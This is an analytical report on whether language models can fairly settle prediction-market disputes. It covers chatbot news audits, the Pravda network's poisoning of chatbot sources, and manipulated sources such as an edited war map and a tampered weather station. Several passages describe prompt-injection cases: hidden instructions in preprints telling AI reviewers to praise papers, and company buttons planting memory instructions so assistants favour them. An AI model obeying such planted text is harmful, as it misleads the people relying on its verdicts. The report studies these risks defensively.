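Raters catch some errors. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note, written during Donald Trump's second term, that said his presidency ended in January 2021. Raters voted it down. Another AI note wrongly said that a broadcast of a large Boston protest in October 2025 was from 2017. X never displayed that note, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that has since disappeared. A draft verdict can therefore do damage before anyone approves it, and traders in a prediction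 market could act on one in the same way.

A Grok answer and the note it cites can also rest on the same opinion. X uses requests such as "@grok is this true?" to help choose which posts to offer to AI writers. The Community Writer drafts its notes with Grok models, and Grok cites displayed notes as evidence. If Grok confirms a claim because a note supports it, a reader may see two sources where there is mostly one. Human raters judge the note before Grok cites it, but they do not repeat its research.

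Grok may also weaken Community Notes, whose human-written notes it uses. Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who projected how active Community Notes would have been without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all lower than projected. Other changes on X at the time could explain part of the shortfall.

### Audits of answers about the news

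News organizations have tested chatbots on a broader range of questions. In March 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, compared eight AI search engines. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that all eight were bad at citing news.

A larger test followed in October 2025. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists judged answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* gives the main results:

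- 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.
- 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions.
- 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

The 20% figure is the most relevant to an adjudicator, although the 45% figure is widely quoted. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The EBU found improvement since an earlier BBC study, but warned that the results from many broadcasters are not comparable with the BBC's original ones.

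NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, regularly runs a narrower test. It puts ten false claims circulating online to about ten chatbots. According to Euronews (2025), it asks about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Each chatbot therefore gives 30 answers.

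NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Nearly all of that increase appeared in the final month, since NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of 20%. Each test uses only ten claims, so one unusually difficult claim can move the average by several points. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes that month's poor results to breaking news, such as the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers.

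Part of the increase may come from chatbots' greater willingness to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that companies had given chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 60 of 100 questions and repeats a falsehood in 18 answers. If it then answers all 100 with the same reliability, it repeats 30 falsehoods. Its false-claim rate rises from 18% to 30%, although 30% of its answers were false both times. NewsGuard also publishes a failure rate that counts refusals, which avoids this problem but treats sensible abstention as a failure. That rate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July.

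NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* gives a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots. The company repeated the test in May, but its announcement, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026*, gives no overall rate. The published figures show no steady trend.

Rankings depend on the test too. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Gemini had the second-lowest false-claim rate of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested, at 16.67%, behind Claude's 10%. Those rates correspond to five and three bad answers out of 30. Two months later the EBU published results that put Gemini last. The results are compatible because the EBU marked Gemini down mainly for its sourcing, while NewsGuard counted false claims.

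Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on emerging news, in which accuracy differed substantially between regions and imperfectly worded questions caused severe problems. In August, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several models had repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after it published its checks, which can help only if a system finds them and gives them enough weight.

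### The dispute over the Pravda network

The sharpest disagreement about audits concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes about 150 sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly republished from Russian state media, officials and influencers. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports a February 2025 warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

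In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the pro-Russian Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers and debunked them in 48.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. The remaining answers, about 19%, did neither.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reached a very different result. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, only 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. How often the chatbots cited these sites depended heavily on the kind of question.

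| Questions | Number of questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that major outlets had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard's test | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Details that appeared only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, which are topics with little reliable information. If no major outlet has written about a supposed biological laboratory in Armenia, for example, a search for it may return little except the network's own stories. An auditor can make the network look powerful or almost irrelevant by changing how many such questions the audit includes.

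Obscure topics can't explain the whole gap between NewsGuard's 33% and the Harvard study's 5%, because ten of the 13 questions in the Harvard study were also highly specific. The style of the questions probably matters too. If NewsGuard used its usual three styles in equal numbers, and neutral questions produced falsehoods 5% of the time, the leading and malicious ones must have averaged about 47% to bring the overall rate to 33%. That is plausible for prompts written to provoke failure, but Alyukov and colleagues note that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, so outsiders can't check. They also object that NewsGuard counted answers as disinformation in some cases where the chatbot had flagged the claim. The two tests also used different sets of chatbots.

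The grooming and data-void explanations partly overlap. Pravda citations on obscure topics fit both, because a propaganda network would have the most influence where nobody else had written anything. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of questions, but they acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. Lawfare describes how a story that spreads across fringe sites can fill such a void until AI systems repeat it. The absence of Pravda citations on widely debunked claims is good evidence against a stronger theory, that the network can overwhelm well-reported subjects through sheer volume.

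This fits the laboratory results on poisoning. An adjudicator is most vulnerable on questions with little reporting, such as whether a small town has been captured, because one side of the dispute may have written most of what a search returns.

Of the 30 answers in the Harvard study that cited Pravda without using it to support a false claim, about a third presented its stories as part of a set of "conflicting reports". Even if the model doesn't accept the false story, an invented conflict could be enough to change a market's payout, as could planted text that makes a model refuse to answer.

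Later tests mostly support the view that the risk is limited. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, counting non-answers as failures. The comparable figure for March was about 52%. NewsGuard may have used easier claims in May, so the chatbots may have improved less than the drop suggests.

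In November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's test claims in an informal test described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). One was that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. That claim was a weak test because it had drawn no Pravda citations even in April (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*).

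The newest evidence comes from a joint test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught this falsehood.

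Overall, the six chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the four search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The monastery question assumed the falsehood was true, so at least some current chatbots can resist a leading question. But news organizations around the world had reason to cover that attack, so the result is weaker evidence of how chatbots would handle a claim that only its inventor has written about.

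### From chosen questions to everyday ones

NewsGuard tests chatbots only on false claims, so a chatbot that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. Among the posts on X that users questioned and Grok gave a clear verdict on, Grok judged 51.4% to be true. If Grok was roughly right, that chatbot would be wrong on about half of what people ask.

As with benchmarks, the overall error rate depends on the mix of questions, and audits such as NewsGuard's measure the rate for only a few difficult kinds. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 35% of questions about viral falsehoods and 3% of all others. Its overall error rate is 3.6% if questions about viral falsehoods make up 2% of what people ask, and 9.4% if they make up 20%. Chatbot companies have the records needed to estimate those shares, and Alyukov and colleagues ask them to publish summaries of how people use their systems.

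Studies of X have the opposite difficulty, because their questions are real but reliable labels are scarce. Wack and Warren had no reference labels for tens of thousands of posts and relied on Grok's own verdicts. In their comparison with fact-checkers, Renault and colleagues had human labels for fewer than 200 posts, and the humans often disagreed.

Outside auditors usually see only a chatbot's finished answer, which isn't enough to find the cause of an error. When a chatbot repeats a Pravda story, it may have learned the story in training, found it in a search, or accepted the premise of a leading question. The company that runs the chatbot could tell these causes apart by asking the same question with search off, with search on, and with the Pravda network's pages removed from the results.

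## Cases in which money or reward hung on the verdict

Most of the chatbot errors in the audits earned nobody any money. In the cases below, somebody stood to win a bet, get a research paper accepted or gain customers if the verdict went their way. People, not language models, reached most of these verdicts, so the cases are good evidence of where interested parties interfere but only indirect evidence of how well a model would resist them.

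### The map of Myrnohrad

In November 2025 Russian troops were advancing on the outskirts of Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. Polymarket users had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would take it by 15 November, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The rule, in Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, depended on how one intersection appeared on one source, the online map of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. The intersection would count as captured if any part of it appeared in red by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time that day, even if Russia later lost control of it.

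The map then showed a Russian advance over the intersection. The market paid out, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map. Some traders stood to profit by as much as 33,000%, which means they had bought contracts that paid $1 for about a third of a cent each.

On 17 November ISW announced that somebody had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" during the night of 15 to 16 November. The next day it removed a map researcher's name from its website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW did not confirm this. The false edit is well established, since ISW disowned it, but the published reports do not show who made it, or whether that person had placed a bet or knew anyone who had.

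The time of the edit is also uncertain. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the advance appeared on the map just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington. ISW's statement dates the edit to the following night. The market's deadline fell during that night, so an edit made after midnight would have been too late to count. An adjudicator would have needed dated copies of the map to check when the edit was made.

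Some traders also suspected an earlier change. On 29 October, shortly before another market settled, ISW's map showed a railway in Kupiansk under Russian control, while two rival maps, DeepState and Liveuamap, did not. This is much weaker evidence of manipulation, because honest mapmakers can disagree about a moving front line.

A model settling the Myrnohrad market could also have looked at the rival maps, but the rules gave it little room to use them. Polymarket's related market on the whole town, *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30*, allowed DeepState's map only if ISW's was unavailable. ISW's map was available on the night of the edit, but it was wrong, so a model that applied the intersection rule literally would have answered "Yes" and the same traders would have won.

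A model could have done better if it had been allowed to wait. The false advance disappeared from the map within a day, and ISW's statement followed a day later. UMA's oracle normally makes an answer final after two hours if nobody objects. The model could also have compared the map with ISW's written reports on the fighting, which even a strict reading of the rule would probably allow.

In *Will Russia enter Myrne by...?* (2026), Polymarket has since told the adjudicator to disregard "temporary glitches or errors in the map". The adjudicator can therefore reject a false edit, but only after recognising it as false, and the clause sets no waiting period in which the mapmaker could correct the edit.

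The mapmakers never agreed to settle bets. ISW told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to this use of its maps. DeepState complained in November 2025 when an outside tool for Polymarket traders displayed its map, and the tool's makers took the map down, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket*. Polymarket had nearly 100 active markets on the war that month, with almost $100 million at stake. Many of these markets did not depend on the position of the front line, including the largest, which was on a ceasefire. A publisher that rejects the use of its maps to settle bets has no duty to bettors to correct mistakes before a market settles.

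### Two temperature spikes in Paris

Polymarket used the automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station recorded sudden jumps of 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and 5°C on the evening of 15 April. On the 15th, the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped sharply. The markets for those two days attracted about $1.4 million.

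NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 that the temperature on the 15th would pass 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. Those figures imply the average price of a contract that paid $1:

119 ÷ (119 + 21,398) = 0.0055, or about half a cent

A win at such long odds is weak evidence of fraud by itself. If the price was fair, about one in 180 such bets would win without fraud, and traders make many of them. Someone watching the live readings could also have bought at a low price just after the jump began, without having caused it. The heavy betting on both days is also weak evidence, because a surprising reading attracts trading.

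Stronger evidence came from the analytics firm Bubblemaps, which found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike and that the bet was 20 times the trader's typical wager. The trader also deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

The best evidence of tampering comes from Météo-France, the national weather service, whose technicians inspected the station. It told DL News that it had filed a police complaint based on the data and on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" (*Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*). It did not say what the findings were.

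No one has proved who tampered with the station or how, though people online suggested a hair dryer or a lighter. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) reports that one unknown user won about $34,000. But DL News describes several winning accounts, including one that made nearly $14,000 on 6 April, and the reports do not establish that one person controlled them. Engadget found no indication that Polymarket had made anyone return the money.

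The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by the ANJ, the French gambling regulator. There seem to be no public reports of an arrest since then. On 16 July the ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website. It based the order on the promotion of illegal gambling, although it also mentioned that the weather bets were apparently rigged. Polymarket (2026) replied that it would challenge the block and was talking with the cybercrime unit.

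Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the station's readings for takeoffs and landings. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist and one of the people who reported the spikes, runs a company that certifies weather data for parametric insurance, so a false reading made to win a bet could also trigger an insurance payment.

### Could a model have used the other stations?

Polymarket's *Highest temperature in Paris on April 16 2026 19C* gives the rule for the following day's market. The rule named the airport station and one website that publishes its readings, Weather Underground, and settled the market by the highest temperature "recorded" at the station. The rule for 15 April presumably had the same wording. On a literal reading, 22°C could be the correct answer even if the air was never that warm, because the station did record it. The rule also required the adjudicator to wait until the day's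 data were final, but that evidently did not stop the payout.

A model with access to nearby stations could easily have detected that something was wrong, since Weather Underground also carries readings from Le Bourget, another Paris airport. But a model that detected the difference and then applied the rule as written would have paid the same traders. To do better, it would have needed permission to void the market or escalate it to people when a reading looked false. It would also have needed a clear standard for "false", because traders who are about to lose will find reasons to doubt a genuine reading.

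Ordinary software could solve this problem without a language model by taking the middle value from three stations. If they recorded 19, 19 and 22 degrees, the result would be 19. Tampering with one sensor could never push the result outside the range of the other two, and traders could check the calculation. The drawback is that the market would no longer be about the temperature at one well-defined place.

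Polymarket moved its Paris temperature bets to another station. Starting with *Will the highest temperature in Paris be 18°C on April 19?*, they relied on Le Bourget alone. By August the rule, reproduced in Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7?*, also specified which of two website displays would prevail if they differed. This removes one source of argument but doesn't protect against a false reading, because both displays carry data from the same station.

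UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot checks its answer against the market price, but this would probably miss false readings like those in Myrnohrad and Paris. Traders bet on how a market will settle, so once they see the false reading, the price should rise towards a dollar and match the bot's answer. Comparing the answer with the price from before the source changed would catch more false readings, since some traders had bought the eventual winner for less than a cent before the edit in Myrnohrad and the second spike in Paris. However, it would also flag every real surprise.

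The Myrnohrad and Paris cases weaken one argument for model judges. An a16z crypto essay argues that a fixed model is hard to manipulate because nobody can easily edit its output the way they can edit a web page. In both cases, nobody had to influence the adjudicator, because applying the rule faithfully to a false source produced a false verdict. The essay also recommends rules that draw on several different sources, which would have helped far more in these cases than changing the judge.

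### Pressure on a reporter

Bettors can also try to change a source by pressuring its writer. According to Insurance Journal, a Times of Israel reporter claimed in March 2026 that Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. Bettors would plausibly care about the wording of one article, because a market on missile strikes can depend on a single detail, such as whether a missile or only fragments of an intercepted one hit the ground.

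If a reporter gave in and changed a story, a model would probably do no better than a human adjudicator. It would find a real article on an established news site, with no sign of the messages that led to the change. Wang and colleagues found that tampered versions of genuine documents did more harm than invented ones, and a story altered by its own author would be even harder to detect. A saved copy of the earlier version would reveal the change, but not whether it was an honest correction. The best protection is a second report by someone who did not rely on the first.

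Using a model as the judge could make this problem worse, because bettors who cannot threaten or bribe the judge have more reason to pressure the reporters whose work it relies on. An operator could reduce the pressure on any one reporter by requiring several independent reports.

### Contested votes on a suit and a minerals deal

In two Polymarket disputes from 2025, the complaints were about the adjudicators, UMA's token holders.

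Zelensky attended a NATO summit in June 2025 in an outfit that the BBC, the New York Post and other outlets described as a suit. According to a16z crypto, a prediction market on whether he would wear one first resolved to "Yes", then flipped to "No" after token holders disputed the outcome. The market's $200 million total is trading volume, which counts the same money again each time somebody trades.

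The photographs clearly showed what Zelensky was wearing, so the dispute was about the meaning of the word "suit". a16z crypto presents the case as a conflict of interest, because large token holders can vote on markets in which they have bets. That is a good reason to distrust the process, but it does not establish that self-interest decided this vote, since a voter with no bet could also have thought that the outfit was not a suit.

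A model that followed the news coverage would probably have answered "Yes". Whether that would have been better depends on whether the rule meant the word as newspapers use it or as tailors do. The clearer advantage of naming a model in the rules is that traders could have shown it photographs of similar outfits before they bet, to learn how it used the word. This works only if the model is consistent, and GPT-4o was not in Wen and colleagues' test.

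The minerals market is a stronger argument for using a model as the judge. In March 2025 traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The market settled as "Yes" about a week before the deadline, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Press reports at the time said that one large holder had cast about five million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification, but refused refunds because, it said, the market had not failed.

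Many traders called this an attack on the vote. The result was fairly clearly wrong, although the question was about agreeing to a deal, not signing one, which left some room for argument. It is less clear that the vote was attacked. UMA's published rules require 65% of the staked tokens for an outcome, so a quarter of the votes could not have decided the result unless other holders voted the same way. Some of them may have believed that the two countries had agreed, while others may have expected "Yes" to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for voting with the minority.

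A model with web search would probably have found that negotiations were still going on. With a week left before the deadline, the right response was to wait. A model that held no tokens would have had no reason to guess how a large holder would vote.

Similar complaints arise outside cryptocurrency. a16z crypto compares UMA's votes with those in the market for credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt. Committees of large market participants vote there on whether a default has occurred, and critics have accused them of secrecy, possible conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions.

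### A website that was a day late

The market on the end of the 2025 American government shutdown went wrong without any sign of manipulation. Its rule named the website of the agency that manages the federal workforce, and that site changed a day after President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November. a16z crypto calls the reasons for the delay unclear, but Trump signed the bill late in the evening, so an update the next day is not surprising.

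A model restricted to the website would have given the same verdict as the actual adjudicator. If it had been allowed to use news reports, it would have chosen the 12th, which was the correct date of the event but the wrong answer under the rule. Traders who had studied the rule and bet on a slow update could then have fairly complained. The problem was in the drafting, since a rule based on the date of the president's signature, with the website as a fallback, would have given everyone the answer they expected.

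A delayed update can move as much money as a false one, and someone who sees only the website and the payout can't tell whether the administrator was idle or dishonest. In the Myrnohrad and Paris cases, the evidence of interference came from ISW and Météo-France, which could examine their own systems.

### Text aimed at automated readers

Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that 17 preprints (research papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favorably. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The potential reward was acceptance by a conference or journal, which can decide a researcher's next job.

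Hidden text of this kind can work only if the reviewer gives the paper to a model. A co-author of one paper defended the practice as a check on lazy reviewers who did so. But a check could reveal that a model wrote the review without telling the model to praise the paper. The reporting established that the text was there but not that it had changed any decision about a paper.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, declared hidden instructions of this kind scientific misconduct. For its 2026 meeting, the organisers hid their own instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, so that a review written by a model would carry a recognisable mark. They then rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had used a model after agreeing not to.

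ICML's result is rare evidence of models following hidden instructions in ordinary use, in work that affected other people's careers. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many reviewers removed the mark before submitting or used a model that ignored the instructions. The organisers also controlled every document, whereas a bettor would first have to get a page into the search results.

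Ordinary businesses have tried to influence AI assistants for commercial reasons. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 different hidden instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries over about two months. The companies had attached the instructions to website buttons that offered an AI summary of the page, so that the user's assistant would remember the company as a trustworthy source and favor it in later answers. Microsoft's figures count attempts, not how many recommendations changed.

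An adjudicator would not normally press such a button, but someone might settle a dispute using a personal assistant that had already stored one of these instructions. The bias would then come from an earlier conversation, so checking every document cited in the verdict would not reveal it. An operator can prevent this by starting each case with an empty memory.

In these cases a careful human would have been a safer judge than a model, because the text was meant for machines and people could not see it. In the minerals market, a model would probably have been safer, because the suspected weakness was the voters' own interests. Neither a human nor a model would have had much advantage in Myrnohrad or Paris unless the rule had allowed other evidence.

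### What reported cases leave out

These cases are known only because somebody noticed them. The Paris spikes were large enough for traders and amateur weather watchers to spot, but smaller distortions might have passed as ordinary weather. Some suspicions will also be wrong, because traders who lose have a motive to allege fraud. Responsible Statecraft quotes a saying among Polymarket gamblers: "If I win, skill. If I lose, rigged." The number of known cases therefore doesn't show how common manipulation is.

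Catching the false source would also be harder than it seems in hindsight, because a model would have to find a few false readings among a great many honest ones. Suppose someone has tampered with the source in one of every 1,000 markets, and a model flags 90% of those markets but also 2% of the honest ones. Among 100,000 markets, it would flag 90 of the 100 with a false source and 1,998 of the other 99,900. Only about 4% of its warnings would be correct, and people would have to examine 2,088 markets to find the 90.

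That could still be worth doing for markets with large sums at stake, or where one map or sensor decides the outcome. But letting the model void every market it flagged would be a mistake, because for every false payout it stopped, traders with honest winning bets would lose their money about 22 times.

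## What incentive theory says about attacking an automated judge

An attack on an adjudicator makes financial sense when the expected gain exceeds the cost plus the expected penalty:

*p* × *G* > *C* + *q* × *F*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack produces the false verdict, *G* is what the attacker collects if it does, and *C* is what the attacker spends, including the price of the bet. The chance of being caught is *q*, and *F* is the resulting loss, including any winnings the attacker has to return.

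In the Paris weather case, a trader paid $119 for contracts that returned $21,517, about 180 times the stake. The table shows the chance of success an attack on such a bet would need to break even. All amounts except those for the bet itself are invented.

| Costs and limits | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|
| The bet is the only cost | 0.6% |
| Other costs of $1,000 | 5.2% |
| Other costs of $1,000, payout capped at $5,000 | 20.6% |
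| Other costs of $1,000, 10% chance of a $50,000 penalty | 28.4% |
| Other costs of $1,000, 50% chance of a $50,000 penalty | The attack never pays |

The risk of losing $119 deters almost nobody, so deterrence has to come from detection, penalties or limits on the sums at stake. Those limits fail if the attacker can spread the bet over several accounts or platforms.

At these odds, a defence can stop nearly every attack and still leave attacking profitable. Anthropic's filters stopped about 98% of attempts in one coding test, a strong result by the standards of security research. But a 2% chance of collecting $21,517 is worth about $430, more than three times the price of the bet. An attack on a live adjudicator might succeed much less often, because the system would first have to find the planted page.

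Long odds are also common near settlement. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that contracts on the losing side can trade near zero once the true outcome is clear. An attacker who buys those contracts therefore earns the highest return from a false verdict when the truth is clearest, though other traders are also most likely to notice the false verdict then.

### Manipulation that followed the money

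The best evidence that traders respond to these incentives comes from Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract, which software settles from a price feed, without a judge. The contract pays $1 if bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examined trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract's launch in February 2026.

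After the launch, net order flow on Binance (the imbalance between buying and selling) rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The rise was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was priced near even, where a small price move could decide the outcome. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds. Sides priced at a 90 to 100% chance of winning lost 34% of the time in windows with unusually heavy late trading against them, compared with 1% in normal windows.

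Some of that late trading may have been honest, since a real surprise would also produce a burst of orders and overturn a favorite, but two comparisons make manipulation the better explanation. The fifteen-minute contract, which settled under the same rule, showed a rise of only about 7% and no reversal. In August, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push then had a sixth of its former effect, and most signs of manipulation disappeared.

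The 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues had identified as likely manipulators made $7.4 million from the suspect windows in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. The researchers had selected these accounts because they had profited, so their profits would probably have fallen anyway, but hardly by that much. Polymarket solved most of the problem by making the source more expensive to move, rather than by catching manipulators.

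### The case for naming the model in advance

Andrew Hall's essay for a16z crypto contains the most developed proposal for an automated judge. Whoever creates a contract would choose an exact version of a language model and write its prompt, and a blockchain would hold an unchangeable record of both. Before betting, traders could read the prompt and see which sources the model may use. After the event, that model would run with that prompt, and its answer would decide who got paid.

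Hall argues that an automated judge has no financial stake in the outcome and nobody can bribe it. Its rules can't change partway through a market, as they can when a platform issues a clarification. Hall says the model has to be predictable but doesn't have to be perfect, because traders can allow for its mistakes if they know what kinds to expect.

a16z crypto belongs to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in cryptocurrency companies. Hall, a political economist at Stanford, works with the firm's research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain projects. The argument may still be right, but the essay reports no test of it, and its publisher stands to gain if prediction markets grow.

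The proposal does address a real weakness. According to Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026 found that a UMA voter had an open bet on the market being judged in more than 300 disputes in one year. Nine accounts held nearly half of the voting power on Polymarket disputes. Using a model would remove the voters' conflict of interest from the first verdict, but not from an appeal to the same voters.

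### What a neutral judge would add

Gensyn, which sells its own markets settled by language models, has tried to calculate the benefit. It calls a judge credibly neutral if its answer depends on the truth and the state of the world but never on who has bet what. UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot does not fully meet that standard, because it checks its answers against the market price, which reflects those bets.

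In Gensyn's design, a model gives the first answer and token holders can overturn it. Let ε be the model's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn an answer. If the model is right, an attacker needs a share of α to replace the correct answer. If the model is wrong, the attacker only has to block the correction, which takes a share of 1 − α. Gensyn weights the ease of each attack by how often the opportunity arises:

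vulnerability = the larger of (1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα

The two terms are equal when α is 1 − ε. At that threshold, overturning a model that is wrong 5% of the time would take a 95% vote, and the vulnerability would be 0.05 × 0.95, or just under 0.05. If bettors can influence the first answer, no threshold brings the worst case below 0.5. These numbers measure how exposed the system is, not the probability that an attack succeeds.

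The calculation supports a neutral first answer, but the 95% threshold has a serious drawback. Anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes could block corrections of the model's errors. Nine accounts hold nearly half of UMA's votes, about 5% each on average, so two accounts of average size could easily do this. The calculation also assumes that all the other voters know the truth and vote for it, which is least likely in a hard dispute. At the 17% error rate in Kota's replay, the recommended threshold would be 83% and the vulnerability about 0.14.

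A deeper problem is that an attacker can change the judge's error rate. Gensyn's definition of the state of the world includes the evidence available to the model, so a judge that ignores everyone's bets still counts as neutral even if it reads a page that a bettor planted or a temperature that someone faked. Its error rate on that question may be close to 100%. Gensyn says it will treat source manipulation separately.

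### A judge that anyone can study

The theory of strategic classification describes what happens when people know how a system will judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a rule for sorting cases. The Contestant learns the rule and can alter a case, at some cost, before the Jury sees it. The Jury tries to give each case the classification that was correct before the change.

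Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600. Applicants can pay $10 a point to raise their scores without becoming more reliable, and a loan is worth $300 to them. Anyone who starts at 570 or above can reach 600 for no more than the loan is worth. The lender can restore the intended cut-off by requiring 630, but then an honest applicant with 600 has to spend $300 to get the loan.

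An adjudicator faces the same choice as the lender when it decides how much evidence to require. Demanding three separate reports of an event instead of one makes a false "Yes" harder to fabricate, but it also makes a true "Yes" harder to establish when few reporters covered the event. The adjudicator has one advantage over the lender, because prediction markets have traders on both sides, and those who would lose money from a false report have a reason to expose it. However, traders who would lose money from a true report also have a reason to attack it.

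Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute nearly optimal rules when the cost of altering a case has a fairly simple form, but such methods probably don't exist in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even a locally optimal rule, one that small changes cannot improve, is intractable under a standard assumption in computer science. An operator therefore can't expect to calculate a prompt that is safe against every strategic trader, but can still make attacks more expensive. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that this theory has neglected the risk of an audit, which corresponds to *q* in the break-even condition.

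Hall's locked model is an extreme case of a published rule. Fixing the version and prompt lets honest traders learn how the model tends to rule, but it also lets an attacker test attacks in private, which raises *p* without raising *q*. Locking the model also prevents repairs. If someone discovers a weakness six months into a one-year contract, the operator has to leave it in place or break the promise not to change the model, which made the judge attractive in the first place.

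A weakness in a model is worth more to an attacker when many markets use that model. Suppose that finding one costs $200,000 and that each use brings in $5,000 after other costs. Nobody would do the research to attack a single market, but it would become profitable after 40 markets. Hall favors some standardisation because traders can't easily compare contracts that use different judges, and because a shared default would attract more testing. These advantages are real, but they have to outweigh the attacker's larger reward for breaking the default, which probably becomes harder as more money depends on it.

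### How far one source can move the verdict

The most common defense is to give the model many sources. *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, gives a mathematical bound on the effect one corrupted source could have. The post is about models that estimate the probability of an event, but its argument also applies to models that decide whether the event happened.

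Suppose the model's estimate *P* is a weighted average of the probabilities that its sources support, with weights that add up to 1. If an attacker changes source *i* from *pᵢ* to *pᵢ′*, the estimate changes by:

*wᵢ* × |*pᵢ* − *pᵢ′*| ≤ *wᵢ*

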